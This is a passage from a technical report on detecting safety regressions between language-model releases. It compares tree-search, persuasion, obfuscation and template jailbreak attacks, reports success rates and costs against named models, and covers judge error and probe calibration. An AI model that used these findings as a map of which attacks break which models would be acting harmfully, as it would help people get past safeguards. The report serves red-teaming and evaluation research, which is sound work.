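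The early tokens matter because refusal training acts mostly on them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* credits this finding to Qi and colleagues, who therefore described safety training as superficial. The finding suggests another graded probe. The tester supplies the opening of the answer and varies its length to see how far into a response the model can still return to refusing. Two models with the same first-token gap could differ considerably on this test.

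Luo and colleagues show that a better internal predictor is possible. They trained one on attack results, using the same internal features, and it ranked successful attacks above failed ones 93% of the time. The figure fell to 87.5% for template types it hadn't seen, and to 72.5% on a separate collection of jailbreaks. The predictor is therefore useful only after attacks have been run, and more are needed when the attacks change. An update may also alter what the internal features mean, which is a reason to recheck the predictor on each new version.

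Internal readings are still useful to developers who have access to them. They give a number for every request, including those the model always refuses, and testers could use them to find the requests with the smallest gaps. A mild attack on those requests can then show whether a smaller gap has made the refusals easier to overcome.

### Fine-tuned models give less consistent scores

Fine-tuning also makes safety scores noisier, which complicates comparisons with the original model. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on two sets of everyday instructions, repeating each run with five random seeds. They scored each version on 440 harmful requests. When they tested each model five times with some randomness in its answers, the fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more than the originals'.

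Some of the greater spread is expected, because weaker refusals move more requests into the uncertain middle of the response curve. The spread may therefore be a sign of lost margin, though a crude one.

The random seed used in training, which affects details such as the order of the examples, also affects compliance. In Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, models trained with the same data and settings complied with 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the seed. Cao and colleagues saw larger differences even at temperature zero. Their three seeds typically gave compliance rates 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds raised compliance by more than 10 points and others didn't.

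These differences matter most when judging whether a training recipe is safe. A single run may be lucky, so the evaluator has to train several models and test them all. A developer comparing two finished versions only has to test those two. If the new version is weaker, its users are affected even if the cause was an unlucky seed.

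## Comparing releases with cheap and searched attacks

Successive releases of a commercial model offer a rougher test of the case for weak attacks, because nobody outside the company knows how much margin an update removed. A tester can still run a weak attack and a search on each release and compare how much their success rates change. A study of three Anthropic models found that the weak attack's success rate changed far more, though probably not because the search's rate was near its ceiling.

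### Tree search and persuasion on three Anthropic models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, 2026), Franco tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A tree search attack revised its prompts for up to three rounds, while a persuasion attack reframed each request once with a human persuasion technique and did not adapt to the model's answer.

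A scoring model flagged apparent successes, and five judge models from five companies then reviewed them. A response counted as harmful only if at least four of the five agreed. (The tree-search rates of 11.5% and 6.1% given earlier come from a previous version of the study, which had three judges, one of which confirmed nearly every flagged response.)

The last column of the table applies the same power calculation as before.

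| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Change from Fable 5 to 5.1, in log-odds | Attempts needed per version to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% | 0.6 | about 720 |
| Tree search, answered prompts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% | 0.2 | about 2,800 |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% | 3.0 | about 110 |
| Persuasion, answered prompts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% | 2.7 | about 90 |
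| Fixed obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run | – | – |

A tester would have needed about 110 persuasion attempts on each version to notice that Fable 5.1 was easier to break than Fable 5. With tree search, the tester would have needed about 720 attempts, each involving many prompts.

Fixed obfuscation, which disguises a request with an encoding or a ready-made frame, was a much worse probe. It succeeded 80 times in 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 times in the same number on Fable 5. That is enough to show a difference, but few testers could run that many attempts. In 1,000 attempts, a tester would expect about two successes on Opus 4.8 and probably none on Fable 5. Reliably detecting the difference between these two models would take about 9,000 attempts on each with obfuscation, 800 with tree search and 390 with persuasion.

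### Why saturation doesn't explain the difference

Tree search broke only 5% of requests on Fable 5, so it had plenty of room to succeed more often. It was also at a more informative point on the response curve than persuasion. If both attacks had tested the same margin with the same steepness, one tree search would have given about 11 times as much information as one persuasion attempt, and a loss of margin large enough to raise persuasion from 0.42% to 7.63% would have raised tree search from 5% to about 51%.

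If both attacks test the same margin but tree search has a much flatter curve, that could explain the two changes from Fable 5 to 5.1, but it doesn't fit all three models. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 were almost equally vulnerable to tree search, so with a single margin they should also have been almost equally vulnerable to persuasion. Their persuasion rates were 3.00% and 7.63%, respectively.

This comparison depends on how many of the five judges must agree. With both attacks pooled, Fable 5.1 was three times as easy to break as Opus 4.8 if all five had to agree, but slightly harder to break if one was enough. Fable 5 was the most resistant model at every threshold.

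The child safety requests give clearer evidence of separate margins. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of tree search on these requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while the success rate of persuasion rose from 0.1% to 4.6%. A change in a single margin would have moved both rates in the same direction. Resistance to persuasion therefore seems partly separate from resistance to search, and Fable 5.1 seems to have lost mainly resistance to persuasion.

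### A new attacker, a new scorer and many empty responses

A change of attacker model complicates this conclusion. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with an open model, Qwen3-32B, and attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer one, Qwen3.8-27B. A better attacker would make Fable 5.1 look weaker than it is. Franco argues that this should affect both attacks about equally, whereas the observed changes were very different.

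A finding by Panfilov and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that argument. An attacking model's success tracked its scores on the social-science sections of a broad exam more closely than its scores on the science and engineering sections. They speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasiveness. A newer attacker might therefore improve more at persuasion than at search.

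Their results also suggest roughly how much better the attacker would have to be. In their median fit, success rises by 3.0 in log-odds if the attacker's exam score rises from, for example, 60% to 89%. A new generation of open models could plausibly supply part of that improvement. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so.

The scoring model also changed, but only in the tree search on Fable 5.1, where the attacking model scored its own attempts. The scores determine which branches the search keeps and which responses go to the judges. The judges confirmed 94% of the responses that the new scorer flagged, compared with 60% of those that the old scorer flagged in the tree search on Fable 5. The new scorer may therefore have been stricter and missed more real successes.

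Panfilov and colleagues tried different scorers with the same two attackers and found that the choice of scorer hardly affected whether any of 25 attempts succeeded. But they had an independent judge check every response, whereas Franco's judges checked only the flagged responses. Franco's study may therefore understate how much tree search improved. Even so, the scorer would have had to miss about 3,300 successes for the change in tree search to match the change in persuasion.

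The third complication is that the models often returned empty responses, which can't count as harmful. Opus 4.8 returned text for 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5 for 56.1% and Fable 5.1 for 76.4%. The difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 could explain the whole rise in harmful answers under tree search. Fable 5 would have matched Fable 5.1's total if it had answered 8% of its blank tree-search attempts harmfully. It gave harmful answers to 9.7% of the attempts it answered. For persuasion, it would have needed harmful answers to nearly a fifth of the blank attempts, compared with 0.7% of the answered ones.

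Comparing models only on answered prompts can mislead because the models answered different prompts. A model that returns empty responses to the most dangerous requests is scored on an easier set. The overall rate is also more relevant to users, since an empty response gives an attacker no help. But if a separate filter produces the empty responses, the rate among answered prompts is a better measure of the model's own refusals.

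None of these complications easily explains the whole rise in persuasion. Fable 5.1 is probably less resistant to persuasion than Fable 5, but by how much is uncertain.

### Random and expert-guided attacks on the same models

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) supports the opposite conclusion. It found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques and tested 1,000 random combinations of them, plus 500 that one experienced tester chose. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one of these domains.

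Only two of the four current models had any universal jailbreaks.

| | Random combinations | Expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Difference between the models, in log-odds | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Combinations needed per model to detect it | about 300 | about 35 |

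The expert's combinations succeeded far more often, but the difference between the models in log-odds was almost the same. This is consistent with both kinds of attack testing the same margin. The stronger attack was the better probe because its success rates were nearer the middle of the response curve.

The two kinds of attack also exposed similar weaknesses in each model. Their success rates across the ten combinations of model and domain had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Timm and colleagues conclude that expert guidance mostly exploits the same weak points more effectively.

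This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only two models, and both kinds of attack draw on the same 67 techniques, so they would tend to agree anyway. Timm and colleagues left out searches that learn from the model's responses, so neither kind adapts to the target, and the comparison can't show whether a low-compute fixed attack would agree with an adaptive search.

Timm and colleagues also compared two releases of Grok. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, and random combinations produced more on Grok 4.5 overall. A tester who looked only at the random total would have concluded that Grok had become less safe and missed the improvement in biology.

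A universal biological jailbreak of Grok 4.5 may still exist despite the drop from ten to zero. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judges with human labels and found that the judges had missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks. A combination that worked on every biological request could therefore score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The threshold also exaggerates small changes, since ten combinations that fell from just above 75% to just below it would produce the same drop.

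For more resistant models, the threshold hides differences completely. Neither Opus 4.8 nor Fable 5 had a universal jailbreak, so the leaderboard can't distinguish them. Franco's attacks on individual requests could distinguish them, although the requests were different.

### Per attempt, within a budget or until the first success

Testers can summarize the same attack by its success rate per attempt, by its success rate within a budget (the share of requests it breaks within a set number of attempts), or by how many attempts or how much money the attacker needs to succeed once.

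Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives success rates per attempt and per scenario for Beam, the company's first open model. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts at each harmful scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded in any domain, but the attacker eventually broke most of the scenarios about cyberattacks, influence operations and general harmful content, and fewer than half of those about biology and chemistry.

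Small differences in the success rate per attempt can produce a gap like this. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds 18% of the time. With a 1% chance, that rises to 87%. The success rate within a budget shows whether a persistent attacker can succeed, which is what the strongest-attack rule is meant to test. The rate per attempt depends partly on how the attacker searches. Reflection notes that Gray Swan's attacker deliberately explores many unproductive paths, which lowers the rate without making the model any safer.

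The choice of budget can even reverse a comparison. Nguyen and colleagues found that an iterative rewriting attack beat a fixed template by 32 percentage points on one model when it could use up to 25 responses and the template only one. When both could use five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. (They also changed how the rewriting search was organized, so the budget may not be the only cause.)

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 attacks equal access to the target and recorded how many calls each needed. The table shows results for three of these attacks on 200 harmful requests, with a limit of 100 calls per request. Each cell gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded, followed by the average number of calls.

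| Model | Rewriting inside a ready-made scenario | Random changes to the text | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.0%, 2.5 calls | 96.0%, 27.4 calls | 91.5%, 16.2 calls |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.5%, 2.7 calls | 93.0%, 23.0 calls | 94.5%, 10.9 calls |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.5%, 3.2 calls | 92.0%, 37.2 calls | 58.0%, 61.2 calls |
| gpt-oss 120B | 97.0%, 7.1 calls | 71.0%, 60.9 calls | 22.5%, 85.7 calls |
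| GPT-4o | 98.5%, 3.8 calls | 54.5%, 64.2 calls | 85.0%, 27.5 calls |

The rewriting attack nearly always succeeds on all five models, so its success rate barely separates them. The average number of calls still separates them, at 2.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.1 for gpt-oss 120B. Part of that gap comes from the few failures, which each count as 100 calls. Without them, the averages are about 1.5 and 4.2.

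The other two attacks rank the models differently. Random changes broke gpt-oss 120B more often than GPT-4o, but tree search broke GPT-4o almost four times as often as gpt-oss 120B. Both attacks used the same judge and the same limit on calls, so this evidence for separate margins avoids the main problems with Franco's comparison. However, tree search's low success on gpt-oss 120B may partly reflect a poor search. He, Wen and colleagues suggest that a different adaptive attack did badly on the gpt-oss models because their refusals were so uniform that it had little to learn from, and the same may be true of tree search.

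To measure cost, *TRACE* (2026) divides the average number of attempts per request by the success rate. If every attempt is independent and has the same chance p of success, the budget B cancels out:

([1 − (1 − p)^B] / p) / [1 − (1 − p)^B] = 1/p

The cost therefore keeps falling as p rises, even when almost every request eventually breaks. It stops being informative at the other end of the scale. Timm and colleagues put the cost of a universal jailbreak at more than $14,200 for every combination of model and domain in which they found none. This figure is always the same because it depends on how many combinations they tried, and it doesn't show how far above $14,200 a model's true cost is.

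Dollar costs also depend on factors unrelated to refusals. Timm and colleagues include the developer's price for each attempt, so a price cut would look like a loss of safety. Their median cost estimate for Grok 4.5 is $164 if the attacker screens each combination on eight requests before testing it fully, and $925 without this screening. Testers comparing two releases should therefore use the same procedure for both and count attempts instead of dollars.

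### Recovering a weak probe from a strong attack

A strong attack that makes many attempts contains weaker attacks, because the tester can count only the first few attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds 5% of the time on version A, and an update that removes 0.5 of margin raises the rate to 8% on version B. For simplicity, suppose also that attempts are independent and all requests are equally hard.

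| What the tester reports | A | B | Requests needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt | 5% | 8% | about 1,060 |
| Success within 10 attempts | 40% | 57% | about 140 |
| Success within 100 attempts | 99.4% | 99.98% | about 1,490 |
| Average attempts until the first success | 20 | 12.5 | about 70 |

A tester who reports only the result after 100 attempts needs about ten times as many requests as one who reports the result after 10, even though both can use the same attack and the same records. Recording the exact number of attempts needed to break each request is more informative than either. With a steepness of 1, it gives 1 − p units of information about each request's margin, or 0.95 for version A, whereas recording only whether the request broke within 10 attempts gives about 0.37. The exact count reduces the number of requests needed but not the number of responses,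 because each request may take many attempts.

In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) report such a curve for a search that evolves simulated conversations. They allowed up to 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests and scored the responses from 0 to 5. A score of 4 meant nearly complete instructions, and a 5 meant a detailed guide that a novice could follow.

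| Model | Score of 4 or more within 10 attempts | Within 50 | Within 100 | Score of 5 within 10 attempts | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 40% | 74% | 90% | 28% | 72% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 76% | 96% | 100% | 48% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 100% | 100% | 36% | 90% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 94% |

At the lower threshold, the two gpt-oss models are 36 points apart after 10 attempts but only 10 points apart after 100. Detecting the gap would take about 25 requests per model at 10 attempts and about 70 at 100.

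Ten attempts are still too many to separate Llama 3.1 70B from Qwen3 8B at the lower threshold, where the attack success rates are 96% and 100%. At the stricter threshold, the rates are 36% and 62%. A stricter definition of success thus has much the same effect as a weaker attack, since both bring the rate down from near 100%. However, a score of 5 requires the model to answer well, not just comply, so a new version that writes better instructions could look less safe even if it refuses just as often.

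Recording the attempt at which each request first succeeds takes no extra testing, and it lets the tester choose the most informative budget later. The tester should choose it using only the old version's results, because trying every budget and reporting the one with the largest difference between versions would produce false alarms. Search attempts aren't independent, since each one builds on the model's earlier responses. An update that makes refusals more or less helpful to the attacker can therefore shift the whole curve without changing the margin.

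A search stopped after its first round can also miss most of the change that persuasion reveals. In Franco's tree search, the first round takes place before the attacker has seen any response, so it takes little more effort than persuasion. It accounted for 247 successes on Fable 5 and 364 on Fable 5.1, or about 3.2% and 4.7% of the requests. (These counts come from a breakdown whose totals differ somewhat from the confirmed ones.) That is a rise of 0.4 in log-odds, compared with 3.0 for persuasion.

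## Choosing and maintaining probes for regression tests

By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, recent models handled almost every prompt in its standard single-message safety tests correctly, which made the tests less useful for detecting changes in behavior. The company therefore generated 140,000 harder prompts. Half were harmful requests with less explicit wording, and half were harmless requests with elaborate justifications.

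| Model | Harmful responses to the harder harmful requests | Refusals of the harder harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.38% | 6.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.60% | 8.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72% | 0.83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82% | 0.04% |

Failure rates on the harder harmful requests were still close to zero. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse on them than Opus 4.5, by 0.13 in log-odds, and the difference was statistically significant only because the test was so large. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 120,000 attempts per version at these rates, compared with about 3,700 for probes with a baseline failure rate of 50%. The harmless requests distinguished the older models well, but Opus 4.6 refused almost none of them.

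Making a test harder doesn't guarantee that its outcomes become uncertain, so the tester has to measure where each probe falls on the tested model's response curve.

### Building a ladder of attacks

A practical way to find uncertain probes is to build a ladder, a series of attacks of one class, ordered by strength and applied to the same requests. Each combination of attack class and type of harm needs its own ladder, because a model can lose resistance to one class of attack but not another, and because uncertain prompts cluster in a few types of harm.

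Probes should be ordered by measured success rate, since an attack's settings are a poor guide to its strength. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) varied the settings of two attacks on small open models. One of them, an iterative rewriting attack, grew stronger in regular steps. With one style of persuasion, it succeeded on 24% of 100 requests to Mistral 7B after one round, 47% after two and 69% after three, a gain of about one unit of log-odds with each added round.

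The other attack encoded requests, and its success rate on the same model ranged from 0% to 81% across 36 settings, with an average of 16%. The most successful setting left every letter unchanged. Scrambling more letters mostly made the attack fail, probably because the model was too small to decode the result. A tester who assumed that heavier scrambling made a stronger attack would have ranked the settings backwards.

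The attack succeeded on every request under at least one of the 36 settings, although the best single setting succeeded on only 81%. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal conclude that a single success rate understates how much of a model is vulnerable, though some of the extra coverage comes from trying 36 times. The main lesson for regression tests is to record every setting exactly, because at the most effective level of scrambling, changing the number of worked examples in the prompt from one to four lowered success from 81% to 51%. That drop is 1.4 in log-odds, almost three times the loss of 0.5 used in the earlier calculations.

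### Selecting probes on the reference model

Suppose a developer wants to test each update for loss of margin in three types of harm. The developer writes a ladder of rewordings in advance and runs it on the current version, A. These success rates are invented:

| Rung | Fraud | Cyberattacks | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Light rewording | 34% | 8% | 1% |
| Heavier rewording | 72% | 37% | 7% |
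| Heavier rewording with an innocent purpose | 91% | 75% | 31% |

The best rung depends on the type of harm. It is light rewording for fraud, heavier rewording for cyberattacks and the top rung for weapons. Using one rung for everything would leave the attack success rate for at least one type of harm near the floor or the ceiling. The developer also picks a rung for each type of harm from a ladder of fixed templates, which makes six groups of probes in total.

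A set of prompts with an average success rate near 35% may still include some that always succeed or always fail. The developer therefore tries each prompt ten times on A and keeps those that succeed between two and seven times. This filter keeps 94% of prompts with a true success rate of 40%, and only 1.6% of prompts with a true rate of 2%. But if the pool contains 50 of the first kind and 1,000 of the second, about a quarter of the selected prompts will be ones with a 2% rate that passed the filter by chance.

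On a retest, the lucky prompts return to 2%. If the developer used the selection results as the baseline, the next version would seem to have improved, which could hide a real loss. The baseline must therefore come from fresh attempts on A.

Fresh attempts don't remove every bias. Some prompts are near A's boundary because of quirks that any retraining would disturb, so their success rates may drift toward the average for similar prompts after retraining. The developer can check for this by also running a random sample of unselected prompts from the same rung on both versions.

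### Comparing two versions

The developer next decides how small a loss is worth detecting. Without such a limit, a large enough test will flag differences that don't matter. Anthropic found no meaningful difference in safety when it examined the responses behind the significant result for Opus 4.6.

In this example, the smallest loss worth detecting is 0.5. Testing each of the six groups of probes at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in about 26% of comparisons between identical versions. Dividing the 5% by six keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. For probes that start at 40%, a one-sided test with 80% power then needs about 335 attempts per group on each version. The developer rounds this up to 400, with ten attempts at each of 40 prompts.

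The developer must test both versions with the same prompts, system instructions, temperature, reasoning setting and length limit, and score them with the same judge. The developer should also run both versions over the same period, in case the serving system changes, and occasionally compare A with itself. If those self-comparisons trigger alarms more often than expected, the test has a source of noise that the calculation didn't include.

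The invented results for A and the updated version, B, are:

| Probes | A | B | Change in log-odds | Chance of so large a rise if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording, fraud | 38% | 41% | 0.13 | 19% |
| Rewording, cyberattacks | 41% | 54% | 0.52 | 0.01% |
| Rewording, weapons | 35% | 42.5% | 0.32 | 1.5% |
| Template, fraud | 45% | 44% | −0.04 | 61% |
| Template, cyberattacks | 37% | 40% | 0.13 | 19% |
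| Template, weapons | 39% | 39.5% | 0.02 | 44% |

The last column treats all attempts as independent. A test that compares the versions prompt by prompt would usually be more sensitive.

Holm's method corrects for multiple comparisons slightly less strictly than dividing the 5% threshold by six for every test. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/6, the next smallest with 5%/5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. The cyberattack rewordings pass easily. The weapons rewordings, at 1.5%, miss the 1% limit, although they would have been significant if tested alone. A cautious developer would collect more data on the weapons rewordings but would not treat the result as a confirmed loss.

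Some developers accept more false alarms. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor each write new replies to past user conversations and compared how often the replies broke its rules. It tested each category of content at the 10% significance level without correcting for multiple comparisons. With ten categories, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 65%. The two significant changes were a rise in prohibited sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and a fall in prohibited mental health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%. A loose threshold is reasonable for screening if someone follows up each result.

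### Investigating an alarm

The developer first repeats the comparison with cyberattack prompts that were not in the first test. Suppose 40 new prompts from the same rung succeed 39% of the time on A and 50% on B. A rise that large would happen by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons, so the loss is probably real and not limited to the original prompts.

People should then read a sample of responses from both versions without knowing which version wrote each one. The sample should include responses the judge passed as well as those it flagged, since the judge may have missed harm more often on A. Harmless requests that sound risky would help show whether B has become more willing to answer everything or worse at recognizing harm. A strong attack on B can show how serious the consequences are, though it probably couldn't have detected the loss of safety.

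The template probes for cyberattacks rose by only 3 points. This doesn't show that B kept its resistance to templates, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 10. A 10-point rise would correspond to a loss of about 0.4.

### What item response theory adds

The ladder uses one model to calibrate the probes. Item response theory can calibrate them with many models at once. In the two-parameter version that Spagliardi and colleagues used, the probability that model m responds safely to test item j is

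P = σ(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ))

where θₘ is the model's safety ability, bⱼ the item's difficulty and aⱼ its discrimination, which is how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. This is the earlier response curve with safety in place of attack success, and with a different steepness for each item.

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted this formula to six safety benchmarks, using results from 29 to 82 models on each. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The scale spreads out scores that look alike near the ceiling and gives more weight to the most discriminating items. However, a model that scores 99.9% gave only one unsafe response in 1,000 items, so its exact position on the scale depends on very little data.

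They then tested whether a few well-chosen items could reproduce a benchmark's ranking of models. Their adaptive method estimates a model's ability after each response, then picks the most informative item for that estimate. The table shows how many items the method needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark, and how well the same number of randomly chosen items did.

| Benchmark | Total items | Items needed | Saving | Correlation with as many random items |
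|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 99.9% | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 95% | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 94% | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 80% | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 96% | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | – | 0.97 |

On HarmBench, random selection did at least as well as the adaptive method. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive method had not reached it after 3,000. On the biology benchmark, random selection came close to the adaptive method, so much of the saving there comes from the benchmark having far more items than a ranking needs.

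Ranking models is also much less demanding than testing for regressions. Spagliardi and colleagues checked each ranking on ten models. If every model swapped places with a neighbor, the rank correlation would still be 0.94. A set of items could therefore meet their threshold but fail to put two successive versions of a model in the right order.

The best items for ranking models may not be the best for detecting a decline. Suppose half of all models always respond safely to an item and the other half never do. The item separates the two groups extremely well, but each model's outcome is certain, so a small loss of safety margin probably won't change it. As Spagliardi and colleagues point out, the fitted values also describe the particular models in the study, and a new group of models could give different ones.

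A developer can still use the method's logic by searching for items near the reference model's ability and then fixing the selection. If the method chose items separately for each version, the two versions would answer different questions, making a paired comparison impossible. Spagliardi and colleagues also recommend fixed subsets for repeated tests. Their best fixed subsets saved between 80% and 99.8% on the benchmarks where careful selection helped.

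### How MLCommons chose its requests and attacks

To build the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 harmful requests on 12 systems. They kept requests that at least two systems answered unsafely, and ranked these by how many systems answered safely. From the top 75 in each of 11 types of harm, two reviewers picked 24 that were clear and easy to transform, for a total of 264. Together, these two rules favor requests that a few systems fail and most pass, which leaves room for results to improve or worsen.

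They tried various attack settings on about 15 other requests and three models, and kept the settings with the highest success rates. That makes sense for measuring how badly known attacks can damage a system's safety, but in a regression test it risks pushing success rates so close to 100% that further degradation would be hard to detect.

The search method *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for choosing inputs by their sensitivity instead. Responses switched between safe and unsafe more often after small changes to inputs selected for sensitivity than after small changes to those selected for attack success. The experiment varied the inputs and not the model, so the result supports the principle only indirectly.

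Whether an attack is too strong to be a good probe depends on the model being tested. The MLCommons attacks used settings that had been the strongest on three models, only one of which was among the eight systems in the benchmark. The eight systems mostly resisted these attacks, and success rates stayed far below the ceiling. Role-play and templates drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, and the weaker categories between 12.0% and 14.9%.

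The benchmark's main measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack

Across all systems, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones responded unsafely less often under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these three may have misunderstood the transformed requests or recognized them as jailbreaks, or that the judge may have misread the responses, but their data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

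The Resilience Gap compares two conditions on one system, so it can mislead testers who use it to compare versions. Suppose version A responds unsafely to 5% of plain requests and 20% under attack, and version B to 12% and 25%. B is worse in both conditions, but its gap is smaller, at 13 points to A's 15. A regression test should compare the two versions under the same attack, and separately on plain requests.

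### How a judge's errors distort the comparison

Every success rate so far depends on a judge. Let f be the share of safe responses that the judge wrongly flags, and h the share of harmful responses that it misses. If the true success rate is p, the judge reports

q = f + (1 − f − h)·p

The reported response curve runs from f to 1 − h instead of from 0 to 1, so the same loss of margin produces a smaller rise.

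Maple and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on responses to attacked prompts. The judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses as harmful and missed 16.4% of harmful ones. With these error rates, a loss of 0.5 that raises an attack's true success rate from 50% to 62% would raise the reported rate only from 61% to 66%. Detecting that increase would take about 1,160 attempts per version, compared with about 250 for a perfect judge.

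The judge can't have wrongly flagged safe responses this often throughout the benchmark. If it had flagged 37.9% of safe responses, it would have flagged at least that share of all responses, but it flagged only 18.65% of responses under attack. The labeled responses came from just 15 requests and were presumably harder to judge than most. Testers should therefore measure a judge's errors on responses to their own probes.

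To limit the effect of the judge's errors, the benchmark grades each system by dividing its rate of unsafe responses by a reference system's. Division cancels missed harm if the judge misses the same share for both systems, but not false positives, which add to both rates. Suppose the reference system responds unsafely 2% of the time and another system 8%. The true ratio is 4, which falls in the lowest grade, "Poor". If the judge flags 10% of safe responses and misses 16.4% of harmful ones, the measured ratio is only 1.4, which falls in "Good".

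*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on the same 596 responses. A model trained as a judge found 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of those it flagged were harmless. The other three judges, all general-purpose models, found between 5.9% and 64.8%.

Gao suggests correcting a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. The correction is unreliable when attacks succeed less often than in the labeled data, because precision falls as harmful responses become rarer. About 45% of Gao's responses were harmful. If only 5% were, the trained judge would report a rate of about 20%, and multiplying by its measured precision of 83.5% would give 17%. Solving the formula above for p gives the right answer:

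p = (q − f) / (1 − f − h)

This works as long as f and h stay the same, but an update can change them. Suppose version A refuses in one sentence and version B refuses with a long explanation, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of A's safe responses and 10% of B's. It misses 10% of harmful responses from both. If an attack truly succeeds 1% of the time on both versions, the reported rate rises from 2.9% to 10.8%, which looks like a serious regression. If the attack succeeds 30% of the time, the reported rate rises from 28% to 34%. Uncertain probes are less vulnerable to this error, though not immune, because fewer of the responses are refusals.

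Nguyen and colleagues sent one model requests in languages with little training data and reviewed 50 of its final responses. In 31 of them, the model had merely translated the request back into English. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases counts these as successful attacks, so an update that changed how often the model translates would look like a change in safety.

### Recalibrating as the boundary moves

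Probes become less informative as models change. In tests of instructions hidden in the material a model reads, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 resisted one set of attacks 64.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted them 100% of the time. On a harder set, resistance rose from 42.3% to 91.0%. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dropped both sets because recent models had saturated them. Astra had already saturated one of the newer tests, scoring 99.99%.

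The tester should move up the ladder when success on a rung falls near zero, and down when it nears 100%. The tester should run both the old and new rungs on the same version at least once to link the two series of results. If the old rung succeeds 5% of the time on that version and the new one 40%, the new rung is stronger by about 2.5 in log-odds. Subtracting 2.5 from the log-odds of later results puts them on the old scale, assuming that both rungs test the same margin.

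If the reference moves forward with every release, small losses can accumulate unnoticed. In the invented example, a loss of 0.2 has about a 16% chance of setting off an alarm in its group. If five updates in a row each remove 0.2, there is about a 42% chance that none of them sets off an alarm. Together they remove 1.0, which would raise an attack success rate of 40% to 64%. A comparison with the original version would almost certainly detect a loss of that size.

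Testers need to keep an old version of the model and a set of probes unchanged over many releases. They should also save the old responses, so that a new judge can score both versions. OpenAI reruns its current tests on earlier models for each new system card, and warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and data change. If the company published only each new model's score, readers could mistake a change of grader for a change in safety.

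The way developers replace tests that are no longer informative can also bias a comparison. For Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreak prompts from attacks designed to break its earlier models. Those models refused less often than Astra, as the company expected. The result shows that Astra resists attacks that worked on its predecessors, but it exaggerates the improvement, as any replay of old attacks does. A test of Astra's successor will need prompts near the boundary between what Astra refuses and what it answers.

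### Keeping some probes unseen

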